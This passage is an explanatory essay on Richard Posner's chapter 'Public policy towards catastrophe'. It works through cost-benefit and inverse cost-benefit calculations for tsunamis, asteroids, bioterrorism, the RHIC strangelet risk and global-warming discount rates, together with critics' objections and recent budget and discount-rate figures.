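# Posner's "Public Policy Towards Catastrophe" and the cost-benefit analysis of extreme risks

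## The chapter and its method: tsunamis, asteroids and bioterrorism

"Public policy towards catastrophe" (2008), by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, is chapter 9 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Posner considers how governments should decide what to spend against disasters that would cause enormous losses but are very unlikely or have an unknown probability. He uses cost-benefit analysis, in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the money value of the harm it would prevent.

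Posner was then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and taught at the University of Chicago Law School, where he had long applied economics to legal questions. He had already written a book on the subject, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which discussed asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, global warming and bioterrorism at length. He argued that all four deserve more attention than they get, and that a simple cost-benefit analysis can handle them even where the numbers are little better than guesses. In *The Big One* (2007), the fullest critical treatment of the book, the legal scholar Edward Parson found the case for taking the risks seriously persuasive but the analytic framework "so rough as to be nearly useless".

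The chapter condenses the book and refers back to it for several calculations, but it opens with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which struck after Posner had finished the book. Within about ten days he was writing about the tsunami in the press and on the weblog he shared with the economist Gary Becker. Kiesling (2005), in *'Splain Me This*, quoted a passage from Posner's *Wall Street Journal* commentary of 4 January that appears almost unchanged in the chapter. His sentences on the asteroid that exploded above Siberia in 1908 also come from the weblog, as a quotation in Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space* shows. Before the chapter, the tsunami passage also appeared in Posner's law journal article *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). These origins may explain why the early pages read like a newspaper column, with round numbers and quick verdicts.

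### Expected cost and the value of a life

The basic quantity is expected cost, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size: C = PL. Posner (2011), in *The Japanese Catastrophe*, gave a worked case after the earthquake and tsunami of that year. If an earthquake would cost Japan $100 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, then precautions that cost $1 billion a year or more are not worth buying. (He calls the $100 billion the "expected cost", a slip, since by his own definition that name belongs to the $1 billion.)

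Deaths make up most of the loss in a great disaster, so the method needs to put a dollar value on them. Economists infer this value from how people treat small risks to themselves. If someone will pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $70 ÷ 0.00001, or $7 million. Posner took that figure from a literature survey by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, who reported it as the median estimate for American workers in their prime. Because the figure reflects how people trade money against small risks, it does not imply that someone would accept $7 million to die.

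The figure has two limits when applied to catastrophes. First, it rises with income, so an American number cannot be used for the fishing villages of Sumatra. Second, most of the studies cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, while many catastrophes pose a much smaller risk to each person. Posner's book uses a much lower value of life for the very smallest risks. Future losses must also be discounted, or reduced by a yearly percentage. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $100 due in ten years has a present value of about $74.

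### The tsunami and five reasons for neglect

Posner supposes that a tsunami like that of 2004 comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, which averages 2,500 deaths a year. He considers some inexpensive precautions: teaching people on low coasts that tremors and a sudden retreat of the sea mean danger, installing sirens and emergency broadcasts, and improving rescue services. He declines to put a monetary value on the deaths and gives no cost for the precautions, saying only that it would probably fall below any reasonable estimate of the average losses. A rough check supports him. At $70,000 a life, a hundredth of the American value, the deaths alone come to $175 million a year, excluding injuries and property damage. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places the cost would exceed the benefit, because the yearly cost of protection has to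 be weighed against 2,500 deaths rather than 250,000.

Posner offers five reasons why governments around the Indian Ocean had not taken the cheap precautions. The first is that a politician who expects to hold office for a few years will probably be gone before the disaster comes, and so has little to lose by ignoring it. His explanation caused some confusion, because he wrote that a once-in-a-century event is as likely at the start of a century as at any other time, yet "much less likely to occur in the first decade" than later. Kiesling wondered how the calendar could affect natural disasters. Readers on Posner's weblog supplied the sensible reading, which Kiesling reposted in *More On Clarity In Discussing Probability*, that Posner was comparing the first ten years with the following ninety. With a yearly probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such event is 9.6 per cent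 in the first period and about 60 per cent in the second.

The second reason is that government is centralised, and its officials have so many matters to deal with that they ignore any risk below some threshold. Third, where a danger crosses borders, small and poor countries may wait for large and rich ones to pay for protection, and the rich ones may hold back to avoid rewarding them for waiting. Fourth, many poor countries are poor because their governments are weak or corrupt, and such governments also manage precautions badly. Fifth, because the value of life rises with income, even a well-run poor country will spend less per head on safety than a rich one.

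The fifth reason is an odd one to list as a failure, since cost-benefit analysis recommends that a country spend less on a risk if its citizens would pay less to avoid it. It explains why spending was low but doesn't show that it was too low. In a talk in March 2005, Posner added a psychological cause that fits the more exotic dangers better than tsunamis. RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a summary by the research institute that hosted him, reports that he called it "imagination cost", meaning that some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

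### Asteroids

Posner's most dramatic example of neglect is the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. NASA spent $4 million of its annual budget of more than $10 billion on mapping the large, dangerously close ones. Yet mapping might give years of warning, and it looked feasible to deflect an asteroid while it was still millions of miles away. Ignorance is a weak excuse here because P is known fairly well. There have been enough past impacts for scientists to estimate how often asteroids of each size strike.

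Reason used the value of a statistical life to calculate a budget. A strike by an object one to two kilometres across might kill a quarter of humanity, and gives each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Someone who would pay $70 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 should pay $3.50 to avoid this smaller risk, so 280 million Americans would together pay about $1 billion a year. That figure assumes the whole risk is removed, which no programme can guarantee, but it is 250 times what NASA was spending.

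Spending has since grown from $3.7 million in fiscal 2009 to $157 million in 2019, according to Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) puts planetary defence at $296.7 million in fiscal 2024. Most of the 2024 money went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the telescope alone $300.0 million, as Kiraly reported in *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). The rest of the programme had been running at about $40 million a year, which would make the total roughly $340 million, though NASA had not published its spending plan for the year by late April, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). Much of this is the cost of building the telescope, and in its 2025 plan NASA expected total planetary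 defence spending to fall to $81 million in fiscal 2028.

Dreier doubts that better analysis explains the growth in spending, since the arguments for searching were the same in 2019 as in 2005. A National Research Council report of 2010 helped, but Dreier gives much of the credit to a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required NASA to find a suitable one. Money for a test of asteroid deflection came later, probably in part because the Maryland laboratory that managed the mission had no other planetary project planned. This somewhat supports Posner's account of political incentives, because spending rose when it served shorter-term goals.

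### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

For bioterrorism there is no record of past impacts from which to estimate the probability, so the P in C = PL is missing. Posner therefore uses inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what the government spends to prevent a disaster by the loss that the disaster would cause. The result is the probability that the spending implies. If the government spends $1 billion a year to avert a loss of $100 billion, it is acting as though the probability were 1 in 100. Posner compares this to working out the chance of a fire from the price of fire insurance. If independent estimates of the probability are far from the implied one, society may be spending too much or too little.

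In the first formula, C stood for expected cost, but now it stands for the government's spending. The two are equal only if the government spends exactly as much as it expects to lose. Much of the later criticism depends on this change in meaning.

The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on defense against biological attack. Posner supposes that the worst attack reasonably possible would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, that is a loss of $700 trillion, which he raises to $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion) to allow for the other harm to a country that had lost a third of its people. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner says "one does not know" the true probability, but this figure seems too low to him. Parson guessed that the real probability was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which is 50 to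 5,000 times as high.

Posner justifies the $7 million figure by saying that there is no convincing reason to put the probability of such an attack below 1 in 100,000, the edge of the range that the studies cover. But this assumes a probability at least five times the implied one, so it partly presupposes the verdict of "too low". Also, an attack that kills one American in three exposes each of them to only a third of that risk, about 1 in 300,000, which is outside the range. Neither point makes 1 in 500,000 a reasonable figure if Parson's guess is anywhere near right, but both show how much judgement goes into L before the division is done.

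Asteroids make a better test because there is an independent estimate of P to compare with the implied one. The calculation is in Posner's book, not in the chapter. As Parson reports it, Posner takes an asteroid two kilometres across that kills 1.5 billion people, values each life at $2 million, and gets a loss of $3 quadrillion. NASA's spending of $4 million a year then implies an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million (the exact quotient is 1 in 750 million). The independent estimate is about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher, which puts the expected cost of such strikes at $12 billion a year.

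Even this comparison needs adjusting, because the estimate of 1 in 250,000 is a background rate that includes asteroids astronomers have tracked and found harmless. By early 2005 they had identified some 700 of an estimated 1,100 asteroids at least a kilometre across. If those were all safe and astronomers had identified a similar share of the larger ones, the remaining probability was nearer 1 in 700,000, which still leaves a gap of about a thousandfold.

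### The next dollar

Posner calls the result of the division "just a clue", because total benefit differs from marginal benefit, the extra benefit from the next dollar. A government should stop spending when the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, however large the remaining danger. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a probability of 1 in 10, for an expected cost of $10 billion, and the government spends $1 billion to prevent it. Dividing $1 billion by $100 billion gives an implied probability of 1 in 100, a tenth of the true figure. But that first billion may have cut the expected cost from $10 billion to $500 million, in which case a second billion could save at most $500 million.

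He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The $2 billion might reduce the yearly probability of the great attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected cost would still be $100 billion a year, but more spending might not reduce it further. Hiring more staff for biodefence laboratories could even increase the risk, since everyone trained to handle lethal pathogens could also misuse them. Haste also raises marginal cost, since an asteroid defence built in one year would cost far more than the same defence built in ten.

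Parson made the objection more precise. He traced the method to the Hand rule, a test of negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the rule, an injurer is liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. Hand left it unclear whether he meant total or marginal amounts. Posner had pointed out in 1972 that the rule leads people to take the right amount of care when the amounts are marginal, but Parson observes that Posner compares totals in the book.

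To see what difference this makes, let E be yearly spending and suppose that it lowers the probability according to

P = kE^(−a)

where k and a are positive constants. The exponent a is an elasticity: a 1 per cent rise in spending lowers the probability by about a per cent. Parson states the result without the steps, which are short. Society pays for the precautions and also bears the expected cost that remains, so the sum to minimise is

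E + L × kE^(−a)

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

1 − aL × kE^(−a−1) = 0

Multiplying through by E, and writing P again for kE^(−a), gives

E = aPL, and therefore E/L = aP

At the best level of spending, the ratio that Posner calculates equals a times the true probability, so it equals the true probability only when a is 1. If a is 0.1, a government that spends the right amount will appear to believe the probability is a tenth of its true value, and anyone who trusted the ratio would tell it to spend more. The P in the formula is also the probability that remains after current spending. Parson complains that Posner gives a single figure for each risk without saying how far existing precautions have reduced it.

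All the same, Parson was inclined to be tolerant, because Posner uses the ratio only to compare numbers that are orders of magnitude apart. The formula supports this. Under the same assumption, one more dollar of spending removes aPL/E dollars of expected cost, which is a times the gap (the true probability divided by the implied one). More spending is therefore worthwhile whenever a is larger than one divided by the gap. With a tenfold gap, a has to exceed 0.1, and some precautions could easily fall short of that. With the 3,000-fold gap for the two-kilometre asteroid, a need only exceed 1/3,000. An extra $40,000 on NASA's $4 million would have paid for itself if it lowered the probability by one part in 300,000, and it is hard to believe that the search for asteroids was less productive than that. The argument has weakened as budgets have grown. Spending $300 million against the same loss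 implies a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is only 40 times lower than the old background rate and closer still to whatever risk remains.

A large gap can mislead if a is close to zero, as in Posner's own bioterrorism example. The remaining probability there is 1 in 10,000, fifty times the implied probability of 1 in 500,000, yet by assumption more spending would achieve nothing. Whether more spending on real biodefence would achieve as little depends on what it buys. Posner mentions broad-spectrum vaccines, international controls on biological research and limits on publishing "recipes" for weapons. Of these, only the vaccines depend mainly on public spending. Parson thought that reducing this risk depends chiefly on police powers, security, and rules about who may do which research and how freely they may publish it. The drawback of those measures is largely a loss of liberty, which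 E does not include.

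## A particle collider with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth

*Public policy towards catastrophe* turns from bioterrorism to a physics experiment to show that cost-benefit analysis can help even under "profound uncertainty". In 2000, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began smashing gold nuclei together so that physicists could learn about the earliest moments of the universe. Before it opened, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. Unlike with asteroids, there are no past disasters of this kind to count, and the surest precaution is not to do the experiment.

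### The strangelet scenario

Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that also contains many strange quarks. If its electric charge were positive, as theory suggests, it would be harmless, because electrons would surround it and keep it apart from other nuclei. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, worked out that once it had grown to about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might consume the whole planet and leave a ball some 100 metres in radius.

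The alarm began with a published comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that questions about safety spread through the media, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that a disaster would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. They thought all four unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an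 ice cube in a furnace. Even a model that deliberately overstated production gave one dangerous strangelet in about 10^46 collisions, and RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

Both teams also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues used this fact to derive upper limits on the chance of a disaster during RHIC's ten years of operation. The limit was 2 in 100 billion if collisions between iron nuclei at lower energies were a fair comparison, but it rose to 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 100,000 under stricter assumptions. If only heavy nuclei at RHIC's own energy counted, the Moon gave no useful limit.

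The Moon is also an imperfect comparison because a cosmic ray hits it at great speed, so any strangelet might fly off fast and break up, whereas RHIC's beams met head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. This limited the risk from RHIC to at most 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 5 million if strangelets consume stars very slowly. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this argument could fail too, because a strangelet might live long enough to start growing on Earth but decay in space before a star formed around it.

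### Posner's sum

RHIC cost $600 million to build and was expected to cost $130 million a year to run. Posner makes a "wild guess" that its research is worth $250 million a year for ten years. He prices human extinction at $600 trillion, and his "best guess" of the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million. This is between Dar's 1 in 500 million and the 1 in 5 million that Posner gets by spreading one of Jaffe's limits over ten years. The expected cost of extinction is then $60 million a year.

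Posner writes that it is "easily shown" that the costs now exceed the benefits, but the chapter does not show the sum. Without discounting, they are equal (in millions of dollars):

Benefits: 10 × 250 = 2,500

Costs: 600 + 10 × 130 + 10 × 60 = 2,500

At the book's discount rate of 3 per cent, $1 a year for ten years has a present value of about $8.53. Without the risk of extinction, the project gains 8.53 × (250 − 130) − 600, or about $424 million. The risk costs 8.53 × 60, or about $512 million, which turns the gain into a loss of $88 million. *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone's (2005) review of the book, gives Posner's rounded figures of a $400 million gain and a $100 million loss.

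The collider fails the cost-benefit test if the yearly risk of extinction is above about 1 in 12 million, which is very close to Posner's guess. At Dar's figure of 1 in 500 million, the expected cost of extinction is only $1.2 million a year, and the collider's benefits exceed its costs by $413 million.

The guess about benefits matters just as much. Parson observed that with benefits of $200 million a year, RHIC was not worth building even if it was perfectly safe, while some people would put the benefits at $1 billion. At $1 billion, the collider passes a cost-benefit test unless the yearly risk is above about 1 in 750,000. Posner thinks his own figure is probably too high, and if he is right, the case against RHIC barely depends on the risk from strangelets. He argues that RHIC's purpose was to satisfy scientific curiosity, and that it is unclear why taxpayers should pay for that.

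The book also misapplies the sum. According to Stone, Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily. But by then the $600 million was spent, and closing the collider would not recover it. Each further year of running would yield $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in operating costs and $60 million in expected extinction costs, for a net gain of $60 million. On Posner's numbers, RHIC should have stayed open unless the yearly risk was above 1 in 5 million.

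### The price of extinction

The chapter takes the $600 trillion figure from the book without explaining it. Posner started with the 6 billion people then alive, doubled that as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each of the 12 billion lives at $50,000, less than a hundredth of the $7 million he used for bioterrorism. He calls the total "extremely conservative", meaning it favours the collider.

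Parson reports that Posner cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold when the risk of death is below 1 in a million, for three reasons. Studies of the value of life do not cover risks that small, and people tend to ignore such risks. People also demand disproportionately large sums to face large risks, such as a game of Russian roulette, so they might accept disproportionately small sums to face tiny ones.

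None of this persuaded Parson, because a lack of studies is not evidence that the value of life is lower for tiny risks. People ignore many small risks, but they exaggerate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk from strangelets is all three. In the standard models, the value of life rises at high risks but levels off at a constant below about 1 in 1,000. Posner's cut would also have an odd result if it happened all at once, because someone who would pay $5 to avoid a risk of 1 in a million would pay only about 5 cents to avoid a slightly smaller one.

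Parson estimated that using a conventional value of life would raise the cost of extinction by a factor of 40 to 100, depending on how one adjusts for differences in wealth between countries. The table shows RHIC's net present value at a 3 per cent discount rate, with Posner's other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly risk | Extinction at $600 trillion | 40 times higher | 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
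| 1 in 5 million (one of Jaffe's limits) | −$600 million | −$40.5 billion | −$101.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner's guess) | −$88 million | −$20.0 billion | −$50.8 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (Dar's main limit) | +$413 million | +$14 million | −$600 million |

So even at Dar's probability, the collider fails the cost-benefit test if a life is worth much more than 40 times Posner's figure. Parson noted that a higher value of life only strengthens Posner's conclusion. That is true if the probability of disaster is 1 in 10 million, but Posner's low value matters a great deal to anyone who accepts a smaller probability.

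The $600 trillion figure also affects the book's verdict on asteroids ten kilometres across, which would kill nearly everyone if they hit. Dividing NASA's spending of $4 million a year by $600 trillion gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 150 million. Such strikes are estimated to happen once every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looks about right. With a conventional value of life, it looks far too low.

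### How far to trust a tiny probability

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both safety teams presented their results. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stressed that their figures were upper limits, not estimates. If current theory is correct, the real risk is zero. This is a problem for Posner too, because his "best guess" lies between two upper limits, and neither review gives a reason to think the real risk does.

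Kent mainly objected that the limits were not low enough to be reassuring on their own. Dar's limit is 1 in 50 million over ten years, and multiplying it by 6 billion people gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. At Posner's $50,000 a life, those 120 deaths would cost $6 million, but at $7 million each they would cost $840 million. De Rújula, of Dar's team, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

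Kent used British rules on nuclear waste as a benchmark. They cap the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people at 1 in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year, even with no weight on future generations. Kent conceded that the benefits of research might justify a larger risk, but said that supporters of RHIC had not made that case. The first version of the Jaffe review had described bounds on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The team removed the phrase after Kent's criticism, and the revised version does not weigh the probability of disaster against its severity.

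RHIC ran for more than two decades, over twice as long as Posner assumed, without a catastrophe. This shows very little about the risk. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving 20 years would have been 99.9998 per cent. Twenty safe years rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only yearly risks above about 1 in 7. Posner made a similar point in the book, when RHIC had run safely for four years, and Stone replied that safe running should lower the estimate at least a little. Stone is right, but the change is negligible for a risk this small.

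There is a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record a failure. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out a simple model of this effect. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in the past and Q the chance that humans would survive it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that surviving humans have such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

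If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this is only 1/11, so survivors who judged by their own history would badly underestimate the danger. If Q is zero, as with a strangelet, survivors would find no such catastrophe in their past, whatever P was.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to find a limit on the risk that is free of this bias. The survival of other planets and very old stars is useful evidence because their destruction would not necessarily have killed anyone here. It cannot rule out vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody would see it coming. For that, they used the date of the Earth's formation, since most observers would live on older planets if vacuum decay were common. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds sterilise a planet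 like ours less than once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, the risk from accelerators is below 1 in a trillion a year. On Posner's figures, the expected loss is less than $600 a year, so the collider passes the cost-benefit test at any plausible value of life.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's late formation is informative only if a catastrophe is as effective at preventing new planets from forming as at destroying existing ones. This is true of vacuum decay but probably not of strangelets, so the argument about strangelets has to rest on the surviving planets and stars. That argument also requires natural collisions to be a fair substitute for RHIC's, which was the weak point of the earlier limits. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000),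 Kent had listed ways in which those limits might fail, but he did not challenge the theoretical case for safety.

A more general doubt applies to every number this small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

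Suppose a sound argument would put the yearly risk at 1 in a trillion, but there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, which happens to match Posner's guess and is 100,000 times the calculated figure. Physicists make mistakes in theory, modelling and arithmetic more often than once in a trillion arguments, which undermines very small risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses one such estimate, the "less than 10^-40" that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave in a talk at Oxford.

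The formula shows that calculating an ever smaller risk soon stops being informative, and that a second independent argument is worth more. It does not show that RHIC was dangerous. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and there is no obvious way to replace it with a measured figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and Jaffe and colleagues had several largely independent arguments, all of which would have to fail to leave their conclusion unsupported.

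### Who should do the calculation

Brookhaven's director picked the reviewers. Stone reports Posner's complaint that the reviewers had a career interest in RHIC's success and even hoped it would produce a strangelet. Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable levels of risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

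Posner's book proposes new institutions that the chapter omits. One is a review board for dangerous research. Another is a science court with no jury, staffed by judges who have training in a natural science and volunteer for the work. The judge would discuss the evidence at a table with neutrally selected scientists. The book also calls for an international environmental protection agency under the United Nations.

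Posner supports a science court because he thinks ordinary courts handle technical disputes badly. Their judges are generalists, their jurors are randomly selected citizens, and lawyers coach expert witnesses to help their own side. The international agency would address each country's temptation to leave the cost of protection to others. Stone doubted that the agency was necessary, pointing to California's action on car emissions.

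One objection is that these bodies would hand political choices to experts. Parson welcomed the idea of stronger international organisations, but his account of the collider supports this objection. He saw the decision as a collective choice between caution and the pursuit of knowledge, which no sum of individual payments could represent. He expected officials to use the numbers mainly to justify what they had already decided.

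A science court could judge whether Dar's limit on the risk from RHIC is sound. But at that limit the verdict depends on whether a life is valued at $50,000 or $5 million, which is not a scientific question. A board that decided which experiments may go ahead would have to choose a value, and its members would need some authority beyond their scientific training to do so. In Posner's favour, the existing arrangement was no more democratic. A laboratory director and four physicists had dealt with the question in a few months, without comparing the costs and benefits.

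## Global warming, discount rates and the value of acting early

Global warming takes up about half of Posner's chapter in *Global catastrophic risks*. The costs of preventing it come now and most of the harm comes much later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. In the collider calculation, discounting only changed the result from break-even to a small loss. But the present value of a loss a century away is about 300 times higher at a discount rate of 1 per cent than at 7 per cent.

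### From gradual to abrupt warming

Posner thought the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which rich countries agreed to limit their emissions, was "either too much or too little". If warming is gradual, the treaty does too much, because the worst harm comes towards the end of the century. He expected that by then scientists would have found cheap clean fuels or ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air, without pressure from governments. If warming is abrupt, the treaty does too little, because carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere much more slowly than it enters, so a modest cut in emissions only slows the build-up.

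Posner's precedent for abrupt warming is the end of the last ice age, about 11,000 years ago, when he says global temperatures rose by 14°F in about a decade. (That figure fits the Greenland ice cores, but the global average rose far less.) He thinks nobody can put a probability on a repeat. But since it could begin at any time, he counts it as a present danger and concludes that the analyst can avoid choosing a discount rate.

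This is only partly right. A government that pays each year for that year's protection can compare the two sums directly. But Posner wants new technology, which he expects to take a decade or two, so the discount rate still makes a large difference. A dollar of benefit in 15 years is worth 86 cents today at 1 per cent and 36 cents at 7 per cent.

The discount rate also affects the size of a permanent loss, even one that begins tomorrow. Parson reports that Posner's book considers abrupt warming that permanently cuts American output by 20 per cent, a loss of $67 trillion when discounted at 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, the same damage would come to about $200 trillion.

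### Two ways round discounting

For harms that do lie far off, Posner borrows the time-horizon method from the ecologist Philip Fearnside. It counts all costs and benefits in full up to a cut-off year and ignores those after it. To match a horizon to a discount rate, he uses the present value of $1 a year for ever:

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r

At a discount rate of 4 per cent, $1 a year forever is worth $25 today, the same as 25 years of payments without discounting. At 1 per cent it is worth $100, or 100 years of payments. A time horizon is easier to argue about than a percentage. Someone who picks 25 years cares about the next generation as much as their own and about nobody later, while someone who picks 100 years gives equal weight to everyone living this century. Posner leans towards the longer horizon and suggests that even 1 per cent may be too high, because most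 people care somewhat whether civilisation survives beyond 100 years.

The match holds for a constant stream of costs, but a catastrophe is usually a single large loss. At 4 per cent, a $1 trillion loss in year 30 has a present value of $308 billion, yet with a 25-year horizon it counts for nothing. The same loss in year 25 counts in full, although its present value is only $375 billion. The match also fails when losses grow. If yearly damage starts at $1 and rises by 2 per cent a year, its present value at 4 per cent is $50, but the first 25 years add up to only $32.

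The British government also uses a cut-off. Since 2018, according to HM Treasury, present-value calculations have stopped at 125 years. This matters less than Posner's cut-off because it is applied on top of discounting, which at the rates then in force already reduced the value of £1 in year 125 to less than 3 pence.

Posner also adds up the risk over a century. If an asteroid ten kilometres across has a 1 in 75 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year, the chance over 100 years is about 1 in 750,000. He thinks that may be high enough to justify spending several hundred million dollars, perhaps several billion. Officials who ignore any risk below some threshold may respond to the larger probability, but adding up the years doesn't change the expected cost. At his figure of $600 trillion for extinction, that cost is $8 million a year, or $800 million a century.

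Discounting is still necessary when the risk is added up over a century. Spending $800 million today to prevent $800 million of expected losses spread over that century treats a strike in year 99 as if it would happen tomorrow. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those losses have a present value of about $250 million, and at 1 per cent about $500 million. Spending several billion dollars would be justified only if lives were valued much more highly than in the $600 trillion figure.

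### When incomes shrink

Posner ends the chapter by suggesting that the discount rate for a future climate disaster might even be negative. People often argue that future generations will be richer and can better afford to deal with such problems, but a great catastrophe could leave them poorer. The Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the discount rate, shows what he means:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, recommended 0.5 per cent for δ, 1.25 for μ and 1.5 per cent for g, giving a rate of about 2.4 per cent. If consumption per person instead shrank by 1 per cent a year, the rate would be −0.75 per cent, and a $1 billion loss in 50 years would count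 as almost $1.5 billion today.

A possible decline lowers the discount rate much less than a certain one. With a 5 per cent chance of 50 years of such shrinkage and a 95 per cent chance of normal growth, the average rate falls only to about 2.0 per cent. But some precautions are useful only if things go badly, when the people they help are poor. The negative rate can be correct for those precautions, even though it would be wrong for a road.

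The Treasury's earlier formula worked in the opposite direction. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) added one percentage point for catastrophic risk, so the prospect of disaster made future benefits count for less. That makes sense for a road that a disaster might destroy, but not for a measure that prevents the disaster. Freeman and Groom treated the two cases separately. They first subtracted half a point from the basic rate to account for rare disasters, then compared the result with market rates and other evidence and settled on 2 per cent. They added a point for ordinary projects, because the benefits tend to rise and fall with the economy. They subtracted half a point, giving 1.5 per cent, for pandemic preparedness and other projects that are most useful when society is in deep trouble. This is a milder form of Posner's idea, because the rate is low but still positive.

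### Official rates in 2026

Britain has since cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. HM Treasury made the change in *The Green Book* (2013), the government's guide to judging public projects, on 28 October 2026. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

The United States has gone back to higher discount rates. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, agencies were to use both 3 per cent, for effects on consumption, and 7 per cent, for effects on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2 per cent. The new version let the rate fall gradually to 1.1 per cent for the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Cordes (2026), one of the revision's peer reviewers, dates its withdrawal to January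 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 reinstated the 2003 version and its rates, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the budget director, Vought (2025), revoked its 2023 revision too and restored the 1992 version, which uses a 7 per cent discount rate for public investment. The White House still publishes A-94 rates every year, but the Office of Management and Budget's *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (2026) limits them to narrower purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy.

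The table shows the present value of a $1 trillion loss at these rates. The British rows use the full schedules that Freeman and Groom recommended, in which rates fall after 30 years and again after 75.

| Discount rate | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | $131 billion | $1.2 billion |
| US, 3% | $412 billion | $52 billion |
| UK review, ordinary projects (3% falling to 2.25%) | $412 billion | $78 billion |
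| UK review, disaster protection (1.5% falling to 0.75%) | $640 billion | $339 billion |

### Paying now to decide later

Posner also considers the case for waiting until climate science improves. In his example, set in 2004, warming has a 70 per cent chance of causing a loss in 2024 with a present value of $1 trillion, and a 30 per cent chance of causing no loss. Spending $500 billion on emission controls in 2004 would prevent the loss. The expected loss is $700 billion, so the controls seem worth the cost.

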